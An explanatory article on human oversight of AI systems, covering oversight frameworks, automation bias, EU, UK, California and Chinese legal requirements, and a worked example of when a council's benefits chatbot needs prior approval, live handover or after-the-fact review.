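# Human oversight of AI systems in practice: roles, operator training and the review of sampled conversations

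## What human oversight of an AI system is

Human oversight of an AI system is the work of watching what the system does and stepping in when its behaviour threatens to cause harm. Examples include a radiologist correcting errors in an AI-written report and an employee reading last month's chatbot conversations to find bad advice. Many laws and policies now require oversight in some form. The people an organisation assigns to this work are called overseers. They include operators, who supervise a system while it runs and can act on its output, and reviewers, who read conversations or decisions afterwards.

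*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" when an AI system performs a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. The term was widely used long before it had an agreed meaning. Researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law spent a week on the problem in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, and the paper's framework is based on the results.

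"Deliberate" means that someone has given the overseer the job, the training and a place in the organisation. A user who happens to notice a mistake is therefore not an overseer. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, makes this point about patients who use mental health chatbots. Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University used the word more broadly at Dagstuhl, speaking of "everyday oversight" by users who investigate and publicise algorithmic failures, and who often find harms that formal audits miss. Under the framework, such complaints give overseers valuable information, but someone must still be assigned to oversee the system. Training staff and building a good interface are not oversight either, though oversight depends on both.

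Oversight is also often divided among several people. An operator may monitor individual outputs while a domain expert handles borderline cases and developers study the system's behaviour over time. This works only if each person knows what they are responsible for.

Monitoring, in this framework, means looking for signs of trouble in a large volume of mostly fine output. It can fail because a sign is unavailable (for instance, when a log omits the documents behind a chatbot's answer) or because the overseer misses or misreads it. Intervention covers anything from correcting one output to halting the system or having it retrained. It includes escalation, which means passing a case to someone with more authority or expertise.

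Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The least demanding form is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is more demanding because the overseer has to recognise a bad output and decide whether to override it (reject, change or reverse it). The most demanding is synergy, in which people and the system together outperform either one alone. This requires overseers to correct errors without rejecting sound output, which would add new risks.

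### Three layers of oversight

The framework divides oversight into at least three layers, which differ in what overseers look at and what they can change by intervening. A chatbot that offers mental health support can illustrate them.

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs before they do harm. Participants at Dagstuhl imagined a control room for AI psychotherapy, where staff watch conversations between patients and the chatbot and can break in.
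- **Systemic oversight** deals with patterns, and its interventions change the system or the way people use it. A reviewer might find that the chatbot keeps giving outdated advice about a drug, and have the developers correct its source material.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual obligations. If the service's contract says that every user who mentions self-harm must see a crisis line number, a compliance officer checks that this happens and can demand changes when it does not.

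Monthly review of conversations belongs in the systemic layer. By the time a reviewer opens a conversation, the user has read the reply and may have acted on it. The reviewer can still have someone contact the user, which may limit the damage, but the review mainly serves to improve the system for later conversations. A service with only a monthly review therefore has no real-time layer.

The layers describe roles, and one person may fill several. People in different roles also need to share information. For example, an operator who keeps correcting the same mistake should be able to report it to the people who can remove its cause.

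Some sources define oversight more narrowly. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), acknowledges oversight before deployment and after decisions but concentrates on real-time oversight, because an operator can then still act before an output takes effect. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat performance monitoring and engineering decisions as extra duties that an overseer may have, outside oversight proper. The wider definition is more useful for judging conversation review, because it includes the review as one part of oversight and shows which other parts are missing.

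### In the loop and on the loop

People in this field often describe a human as "in the loop" or "on the loop", and use both terms loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the spatial metaphor with a causal test. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default, but the person can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch.

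A practical way to apply the test is to ask whether the outputs stop when the person goes home. If they stop, the person was in the loop. If they continue, the person was on the loop at most. Similar rules can differ in this respect. If nothing goes out until a supervisor approves it, the supervisor is in the loop, and their absence or distraction causes delay. If everything goes out after thirty seconds unless the supervisor objects, the supervisor is on the loop, and an absent or distracted supervisor lets everything through.

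*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google medical chatbot whose advice a physician must approve before it reaches the patient. It was tested on 60 simulated scenarios with actors as patients. The chatbot asks about symptoms and medical history but withholds any individual diagnosis or treatment advice. It then drafts a case note and a message to the patient. A physician reads these beside the full transcript, edits them, and either authorises the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The physician is therefore in the loop for the advice, but no human is in the loop for the questions, which the chatbot asks unaided while a second AI component screens its replies for medical advice it should withhold. Labels such as "in the loop" thus apply to particular decisions, and a single service may need several.

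Vedadi and colleagues call their arrangement "asynchronous oversight" because the physician works after the conversation has ended. Baum and Laux use "asynchronous" differently, for periodic review of logs after the outputs have taken effect. Such review can alter future behaviour but not the decision already made. A monthly reading of chatbot conversations is on-the-loop oversight of this delayed kind. If the organisation held every answer until someone had reviewed it, the reviewer could still stop a bad answer despite the delay. Whether the reviewer can act before the output takes effect matters more than how much time has passed. Baum and Laux also recognise an anticipatory form, in which people set limits on the system in advance and revise them based on how it behaves.

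A gate that requires human approval is not always the safer design, because a clerk who clicks "approve" on every case without reading is in the loop but oversees nothing. Baum and Laux define the overseer's role as an on-the-loop role. By their definition, an overseer has the preparation and the position to monitor and intervene, whether or not the process also requires that person's approval. The physician in the Google study is both in the loop and on the loop. Holding both roles makes a person familiar with the cases but takes away some critical distance, and where nobody else can do the job, Baum and Laux recommend an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance layer. Their definition is partly a choice about words, and other writers count mandatory approval as a form of oversight. Under either definition, a person's position in the process doesn't determine whether they can do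 any good there.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for an overseer to reduce risk. They derive these from the observation that a person reliably averts a harm only if some available action would avert it, the person knows of the danger and the remedy, they are able to carry out the action, and they want to do so.

- **Power to intervene** ("causal power"). The overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
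- **Access to information** ("epistemic access"). The overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose a response. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Agency** ("self-control"). The overseer can decide on a course of action and follow through, which takes attention and a fit state of mind.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer means to reduce risk, with due regard for users and others whom the system affects.

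In an invented case from the control room described above, a user writes that she plans to stop taking her prescribed medication, and the chatbot encourages her. The operator on duty can see the conversation, has a button that pauses the chatbot, is thinking clearly and wants to help. She presses the button and takes over.

Now suppose that the button only files a request, which nobody reads until morning. The operator sees the danger but can do nothing about it. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a "pseudo-option". Or suppose the button works, but the screen shows only a one-line summary, "medication question answered", so she has no reason to press it. Even if she can see the full text, she may be in the eleventh hour of a shift and too tired to take it in. And an alert, well-informed operator with a working button may still let the conversation run if her employer pays a bonus for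 uninterrupted chats. In each case, three conditions hold but the user gets no help.

Real systems have failed in each of these ways, and the EDPS describes several. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it. Polish employment advisers could formally override a program that sorted job seekers into categories, but they had trouble judging its output, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 was watching a television show on her phone. Staff on Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, worked to targets that rewarded the number of debt notices more than their accuracy.

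These cases also show that the conditions overlap. The Polish advisers lacked information as well as freedom to act, and the EDPS extends "agency" to cover operators who are too afraid of the consequences to override the system. Similarly, in an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. This result concerns how knowledgeable participants felt, not how much they knew, but overseers who believe that their choices make no difference have little reason to stay informed.

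All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues leave competence off the list because they regard it as a means of meeting the conditions. They also point out that the first three conditions are the ones required for moral responsibility. An organisation that names a supervisor without providing these conditions has someone to blame when things go wrong but has not made its users safer.

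### Automation bias

People tend to accept automated output and discount evidence against it, even when that evidence is on the screen. This tendency is called automation bias. A standard definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, separates two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the automated system did not flag it, as when a reviewer skims a harmful conversation because the software marked it "low risk". In a commission error, the person follows the system's advice although it is wrong, as when a reviewer deletes a sound answer because the software marked it "unsafe". *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that checks prescriptions, found both. Laziness only partly explains the bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*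 points to mental shortcuts and to the belief that the system's judgement is better than one's own, and adds that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and the person's accountability. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system is usually right, it is even rational to turn one's attention elsewhere. After a long run without bad consequences, this inattention can become what psychologists call "learned carelessness", so a very reliable chatbot may be harder to oversee than a mediocre one.

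### Presence and prevention

An organisation can easily show that a person was present by producing a job title, a rota, a log of approvals or a count of conversations read. None of these is evidence that the person prevented any harm. Gaube and colleagues warn that the mere presence of overseers may create an illusion of control.

The two can be far apart, as in a case involving ChatGPT. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI wrote to Canada's AI minister that its automated system had detected the perpetrator's account in June 2025 and that the account had then gone to human review. The company closed the account but did not alert the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. After the deaths, OpenAI made a systemic correction by changing its referral rules, and The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, quoted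 the company as writing that it would report the same account today. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (Bond, 2026) reports a different account of the original decision. The lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which the company denies.

According to OpenAI, the reviewers applied a threshold that the company has since revised. According to the lawsuits, people inside the company recognised the danger but lacked the power to act on it. Nobody can know whether a call to the police would have stopped the attack. On either account, an entry reading "human review completed" would have been true. To learn whether oversight prevents harm, an organisation has to find out which failures occurred, how many its overseers caught, and whether the correction came in time.

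## What the law requires of organisations and their overseers

Two European Union laws contain the best-known duties on human oversight. The AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, regulates AI systems by risk, and its oversight duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk because of what they are for. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits decisions that a machine makes alone when they have important effects on a particular person. These rules usually do not cover a chatbot that only gives information, so much of the conversation review organisations do is voluntary.

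### What the AI Act requires of providers

The Act divides responsibility between two kinds of organisation. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. A city council that buys software to assess benefit claims is a deployer, and a council that builds its own is both. (The Act calls all such organisations "operators", so the word has a different meaning there.)

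Article 14 places a design duty on the provider. The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the assigned overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
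- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

The provider can build an oversight measure into the product, specify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A provider of claims software might build in a button that suspends automatic refusals and specify that a caseworker must check every refused claim above a certain sum. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe these measures and, where relevant, to explain how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the system's logs.

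For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, the Act also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Union or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

Article 14 closely matches two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, namely power to intervene and access to information. It does much less to help an overseer who is exhausted or whose employer rewards speed. Those problems fall mainly to the deployer, because a provider cannot control them from a distance.

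### What the AI Act requires of deployers

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties, and VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from the German electrical engineering association, summarises the main ones. The deployer must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system's operation and suspend use if a risk emerges. It must also make sure that any input data it controls suit the system's purpose.

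The article also requires that overseers have "the necessary support". A deployer that suspends a system because of a risk must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority. Deployers and providers must both keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

Article 26 therefore requires more than giving somebody the title of AI supervisor. If the instructions for the claims software require a caseworker to check each large refusal before it goes out, a council that instead reads a monthly sample of refusals is not following them, however careful the review. The duty to suspend also implies that somebody can act between reviews. If a caseworker discovers that the software misreads payslips, the council needs a person with the authority to stop it that day.

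Article 4, on AI literacy, applies much more widely than Articles 14 and 26 because it covers providers and deployers of all AI systems, whatever their risk. It became weaker in 2026. The original version required organisations to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. The new version requires them to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and states that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. They must still consider these operators' experience and training, the context of use, and the people on whom they use the system.

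The change did not lower the standard in Article 26. A council might satisfy Article 4 with a general course for all its staff, but the person who oversees a high-risk system must be competent to do so.

### Dates and draft standards

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to anyone. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the Official Journal published it on 24 July 2026 and it entered into force three days later. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the postponement first among the changes that companies should prioritise. The dates are now:

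- **27 July 2026:** the weaker literacy duty in Article 4 replaced the original one, which had applied since February 2025.
- **2 December 2027:** the high-risk duties start to apply to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits.
- **2 August 2028:** they start to apply to AI in products that already need safety certification under EU law.

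Technical standards are supposed to turn Article 14 into concrete engineering requirements. Once the Official Journal cites a standard as harmonised, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Many guides name EN 18229-1 as the future standard on human oversight. VDE described it that way in February 2026, as did AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisory agency, in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which offers recommendations until the standards are ready.

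That description is out of date. The *AI trustworthiness framework* from CEN, the European standards body, shows that Part 1, the draft of EN 18229-1, now deals only with logging. CEN submitted Part 1 for comment in May 2026 and forecasts publication in May 2027. Human oversight has moved to Part 3, prEN 18229-3. The German edition of Part 3, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), appeared on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October.

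The final versions could come sooner than usual because CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided, as an exceptional measure, that AI standards could skip the formal vote if the comment stage went well. Until the final versions come out, neither part gives a provider any legal presumption of compliance.

DIN lists three categories of oversight measures in the draft of Part 3: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. The draft also has clauses on the time available to react and on situations where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. This structure suggests that a provider would have to justify relying on retrospective review by considering how quickly harm could occur.

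### Why most information chatbots fall outside the high-risk duties

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk and says that most AI systems pose limited risk or none. High-risk systems include certain safety components and systems for listed purposes, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and controlling access to essential services. Talking to the public is not a listed purpose, so a chatbot that explains opening hours, tax deadlines or the rules of a housing allowance is not high-risk merely because people rely on its answers.

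Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. Annex III covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A service that explains who can claim a housing allowance and links to the form would probably fall outside the high-risk category. The category probably would include a service that asks for the user's income, rent and household size, and sends caseworkers an assessment of whether the user qualifies.

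A chatbot that tells users "you do not qualify" and passes nothing to a caseworker is harder to classify. It makes no official decision, but users may never apply if they believe its answer. A disclaimer does not necessarily determine the classification, because the Act determines intended purpose partly from the provider's promotional material. A company that advertises an "eligibility checker" will find it hard to argue that the product only gives general information.

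Article 6 also exempts some listed systems if they pose no significant risk and do not materially influence decisions. Examples include systems that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which means automatically using their personal data to evaluate things such as their finances, health or behaviour. The second housing service would therefore have difficulty using the exemption.

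Article 50 requires providers of ordinary chatbots to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This transparency duty doesn't require anyone to watch the conversations. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the 2026 postponements do not cover the duty.

Other law can still make an organisation liable for what its chatbot tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Consumer law, professional rules and contracts can have similar effects. They give an organisation good reasons to check its chatbot's answers but rarely specify how, so the organisation has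 to decide for itself what oversight is adequate.

### "Meaningful" involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan or a benefit would normally qualify. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the organisation needs safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, these must at least allow the person to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

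Regulators ask whether human involvement is meaningful, because otherwise a clerk could approve every case unread and the decisions would not count as "solely" automated. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, applies a similar standard to reviews that people request. The reviewer must have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision" and should assess all the relevant data, according to a Board passage quoted by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

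An automated score can itself count as the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender then draws on strongly. Organisations therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between a scoring company and a lender.

The largest penalty under Article 22 so far is the €824,990,000 fine that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber in August 2026. *Automated decisions* (2026), an account of the case by the French authority, CNIL, traces it to a complaint that a human rights association brought in 2020 for more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands. Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated some drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud, and had deactivated others temporarily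 or permanently because of low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, which deprived drivers of income from the platform.

The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber will appeal. The company also says that people now take part in such decisions and that drivers can challenge them (Hennis, 2026, *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*). Hennis notes that organisations that buy their software cannot transfer the Article 22 duty to the supplier by contract, because it binds whoever decides about the person.

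The authority found no human intervention at all, so the fine does not show how much would have been enough. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) describes an earlier Dutch case that comes closer to answering this. Uber argued that it had a human in the loop, but on the facts the court considered these reviews only a symbolic act, and it ruled in favour of the drivers. Together, the cases establish that human review must take place and must be more than token, but they set no minimum for time spent, cases read or decisions changed.

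Regulators have tried to fill this gap with guidance. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's draft, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), quoted a complaint about the "scarce precedents" in European and national courts. The authority issued its guidelines that July. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government summary, explains that the guidelines contain questions for organisations about people, technology, design, process and governance.

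The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is more concrete. The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions, as a self-assessment tool and not as a test of legal compliance. It asks whether:

- the operator's task description explicitly includes the power to override decisions;
- operators can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal;
- each operator has a maximum workload per shift;
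- more than one person independently checks high-stakes decisions;
- the organisation samples decision logs at a defined rate, for which the EDPS gives 10% as an example.

Sampling is one of several dozen controls in the checklist, and the EDPS presents it as a form of auditing, separate from the operator's power to intervene. The checklist also warns against using people to compensate for a bad system. If a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the EDPS advises against putting it into production until the organisation has dealt with the risks.

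### The British test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its rules on automated decision-making. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, explains that new Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. They turned a general prohibition with exceptions into a more permissive system based on safeguards, although stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records.

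In March, the ICO opened a consultation on *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), its draft guidance on the new articles. The guidance was apparently still unfinished in November, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

The ICO distinguishes human *involvement*, which comes before a decision takes effect, from human *intervention*, which comes afterwards at the request of the person affected. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment software, a decision is not solely automated if someone has real influence over it before the organisation applies it, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

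The evidence in the ICO's study often suggested that employers did not meet this test, though most believed they did because a manager chose which candidates went through. In one of the ICO's examples, software rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager makes the final click.

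Meaningful human involvement can vary between candidates within a single hiring process. An employer's care over shortlisted candidates does not show that anyone was meaningfully involved in rejecting the others. The ICO also does not accept the argument that people were involved because they configured the software. Design work happens long before any decision about a particular candidate, so it cannot change that candidate's outcome.

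According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), also a draft, a reviewer who intervenes in an automated decision needs suitable training and the authority to change it. They should see the data the system used and consider any new evidence from the person affected. The organisation must respond to a request for intervention within one month, or within three if the request is complex or the person has made several. It should also track the results of these reviews, since frequent changes to decisions may indicate a fault in the system.

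The same draft rules out spot checks as a way to meet this safeguard. The person affected has a right to start the review, and spot checks do not give them that opportunity because the organisation picks the cases. Spot checks can still help an organisation find faults in its system, but they do not provide a review for people whose cases were not sampled.

### California's definition

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology, which the state's privacy regulator completed in 2025, include a binding definition of human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, review and analyse that output along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If any of these elements is missing, the technology counts as having replaced human decision-making.

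The rules apply to businesses covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act that use such technology for significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Businesses that already do so have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Covered businesses must notify people in advance, explain on request how the technology was used, and in many cases let people opt out. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

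The British and Californian tests are similar. The manager who glances at red-rated candidates would probably fail in California too, because the test there requires analysis. Failing has different consequences in the EU, where an organisation needs one of the three exceptions before it can make the decision automatically. British and Californian organisations may generally proceed if they respect the rights the law gives the people affected. None of these tests applies to a chatbot that gives information without deciding anything about the user.

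### Companion chatbots

Laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, regulate the conversation itself, whether or not it leads to a decision. These laws respond largely to fears about users in crisis.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to maintain a protocol to prevent the chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the protocol must refer them to a crisis service, such as a hotline. Software can do all of this, and the law doesn't require a person to read or join the conversation. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many of these referrals they made. That count won't include users in crisis whom the software failed to recognise. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, so it doesn't cover most information chatbots.

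In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft measures on human-like AI services. They would require a person to take over the conversation when a user explicitly says they intend to kill or harm themselves, and the provider would also have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The draft is not binding, so a company offering such a service in China would need to check the text in force, which may differ.

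A takeover rule of this kind requires a detector that identifies the danger and trained staff who are available whenever the service is running. A monthly review could only check whether takeovers had happened when they should have.

### The rules compared

In the last column, "interpretation" marks a reading that no authority has confirmed.

| Rule | Who is bound | What the human must be able to do | Could after-the-fact sampling alone satisfy it? |
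|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers of high-risk systems | Understand and monitor the system, override its output and stop it | Probably not, because people must be able to intervene during use (interpretation) |
| AI Act, Article 26 (same dates) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Oversee competently, with authority and support; the deployer must also be able to suspend use | No, if the instructions require more; otherwise doubtful, because the deployer must also monitor and suspend (interpretation) |
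| AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | No specific power; the organisation must support staff's AI literacy | No, because sampling does not in itself develop literacy (interpretation) |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that make significant decisions about people | Consider the individual case and change the decision | No, because most people would receive no individual review (interpretation) |
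| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | The same, in the UK | Influence the decision before it applies, or review it when the person asks | No, according to the ICO's draft guidance |
| California's automated-decision rules | Covered businesses that make significant decisions | Interpret and analyse the output, and make or change the decision | No, because decisions outside the sample would have no human involvement (interpretation) |
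| California SB 243 | Companies that offer companion chatbots | No human role specified; the system must refer users in crisis to help | No, because the referral must reach the user when the danger appears (interpretation) |
| China's draft measures on human-like AI | Providers of such services | Take over the conversation when a user announces suicide or self-harm | No, because the takeover must happen during the conversation (interpretation of the draft) |

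## Deciding whether a person acts before, during or after the AI's output

An organisation that runs an information chatbot usually has to decide for itself when a person checks the answers. It can have staff approve each answer before it is sent, monitor conversations live so that an operator can take over, or review answers afterwards. Most services need a mixture, because the same chatbot may give out both opening hours and appeal deadlines.

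### What it costs to check everything

In an invented example, a city council's chatbot explains who can claim benefits, which documents to send and how to appeal, but it does not decide claims. It holds 40,000 conversations a month, at all hours. The council's advisers work from nine to five on weekdays.

Suppose the council wants a person to check every conversation. At two minutes each, that takes 80,000 minutes a month, or about 1,333 hours. If a full-time employee has 140 hours a month left after leave, meetings and training, the council needs 9 to 10 people who do nothing else. Two minutes is enough to read a short exchange but rarely enough to look up the rule behind an answer, and allowing four minutes would raise the number to 19. This and the other staffing calculations for the council are illustrations.

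Live monitoring requires somebody to be on duty even when nothing happens. Keeping one operator at a desk around the clock takes about 730 hours a month, or more than five full-time staff. Few councils could pay for either arrangement across the whole service, so this council has to decide which conversations need a person most.

### Four tests for each kind of output

The council can sort its chatbot's answers by kind and put four questions to each.

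1. **How severe is the harm if the answer is wrong?** The worst plausible result matters more than the average one. A wrong closing time costs the user a bus fare, while a wrong appeal deadline can cost months of rent.
2. **Can anyone reverse the harm?** A remedy helps only if somebody discovers the mistake. The council may be able to backdate a late claim, but that is no use to a woman who believed the chatbot when it said she didn't qualify, and never came back.
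3. **How fast does the harm occur?** The council should compare this with the time a person needs to notice the problem and act. In a monthly review, some mistakes are already a month old when a reviewer first sees them.
4. **How many cases are there?** The number determines whether the available staff can check them properly. It has no bearing on how much harm is acceptable.

Reviewing outputs afterwards is enough if the harm is minor, or if it is reversible and develops slowly enough for the review to catch it. Prior approval suits cases where the harm could be severe and hard to reverse, and the user can wait for an answer. If the user cannot wait in such cases, the service needs a person to monitor conversations live and take over when necessary.

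When a kind of output calls for approval or handover but there are too many cases for the staff to handle, the council should restrict the chatbot, for example by having it show a fixed text written by an adviser or send the user straight to a person. Switching to a monthly review because the staff can manage it would not reduce the harm.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, suggests similar criteria. Its June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, recommends choosing the form of oversight according to a system's importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. The FSB says human approval of every decision might be appropriate where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim.

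For the council, the tests might give these results:

| Kind of answer | Conversations a month | Likely harm if wrong | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours, forms and addresses | 26,000 | A wasted trip or a short delay | After-the-fact review |
| General rules on benefits | 11,200 | A late claim, which the council can usually backdate | After-the-fact review |
| Whether this user qualifies | 2,000 | The user never claims | Prior approval |
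| The appeal deadline in this user's case | 700 | The user loses the right to appeal | Prior approval, or handover if the deadline is close |
| Homelessness tonight, violence at home or thoughts of suicide | 100 | Serious injury or death, possibly within hours | Live handover |

Prior approval now covers 2,700 conversations a month. If an adviser spends six minutes on each, the work takes 270 hours, or about two full-time staff. The council gets a more careful check where it matters, in about a fifth of the staff time that a two-minute check of every conversation would take. The chatbot can still collect the facts and draft the reply, much as Google's medical chatbot does for its supervising physicians. But drafting individual assessments may bring the service into the AI Act's high-risk category. If the council doesn't want the duties that come with that category, it can have the chatbot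 pass these questions to an adviser without attempting an answer.

The numbers in the table are guesses until the council has looked at real conversations. A user may also start by asking for a form and mention an eviction notice ten messages later, so the service has to reassess how it sorts the conversation after each message.

### How a handover works

At 4.40 pm on a Thursday, a user asks a council's chatbot how to claim a housing allowance, then adds that her landlord has changed the locks. She and her son have nowhere to sleep.

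A handover to a person needs a trigger. The council could use a rule that covers any mention of losing one's home, a button marked "talk to a person", or a low confidence score from the software. The FSB gives the example of a chatbot that alerts human agents when it detects frustration or when requests exceed its capability. These triggers catch different cases, so a service should have several, and the button should work however the software rates the conversation.

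The chatbot stops giving advice on the problem and tells the user that an adviser will take over, roughly how long the wait will be, and whom to call if she is in danger before then. Without this notice, she may leave or mistake the next automated message for one from the adviser.

The adviser receives the full transcript, the reason for the alert and any details the user has given. Gaube and colleagues point out that a safe transfer requires situational awareness, meaning the person taking over understands what is going on. The adviser particularly needs to know what the chatbot has told the user, because some of it may need correcting. A summary at the top saves time, but if the software failed to identify the point of the conversation, the summary will probably omit it too.

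The maximum response time depends on how quickly harm could occur. The council might promise an answer within five minutes and pass the alert to a second adviser if nobody accepts it within two minutes. It should record the actual waiting times. A handover that takes an hour is closer to a callback service, and the user should know that before deciding whether to wait.

If she had written at 5.10, no adviser would have been there. The council's advisers work 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so for about three-quarters of the time the chatbot has nobody to hand over to. During those hours it should say that no adviser is available, give the number of the emergency housing service, and offer to have an adviser call in the morning. The council must check that the emergency service answers its phone at night. If no such service exists, the council needs an on-call adviser. Promising that "someone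 will be with you shortly" would be worse than no handover, since she might wait instead of looking for shelter.

The adviser also needs to know when the handover ends. If the chatbot resumes as soon as the adviser stops typing, it may contradict what the adviser has just said. The simplest rule is that only the adviser can return the conversation to the chatbot. This rule does not cover who may stop the whole service.

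### Cases the system fails to hand over

A handover depends on someone or something detecting that the case needs a person. According to the EDPS, people often wrongly assume that automated systems will transfer control in unusual cases. Systems are often poor at assessing the limits of their own abilities, and designers cannot foresee every situation. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may carry on if nobody has built a mechanism to hand the case over.

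The EDPS gives the example of Babylon Health's symptom checker, part of a service for patients of the UK's National Health Service. In 2018 the Care Quality Commission, England's health regulator, raised concerns about it. The chatbot had failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks, and had suggested that a woman with a breast lump might have "hysteria". Two years later, a BBC investigation found that it still could not consistently identify critical symptoms. A rule that sent every heart attack flagged by the chatbot to a doctor would not have helped the patients whose heart attacks it failed to detect.

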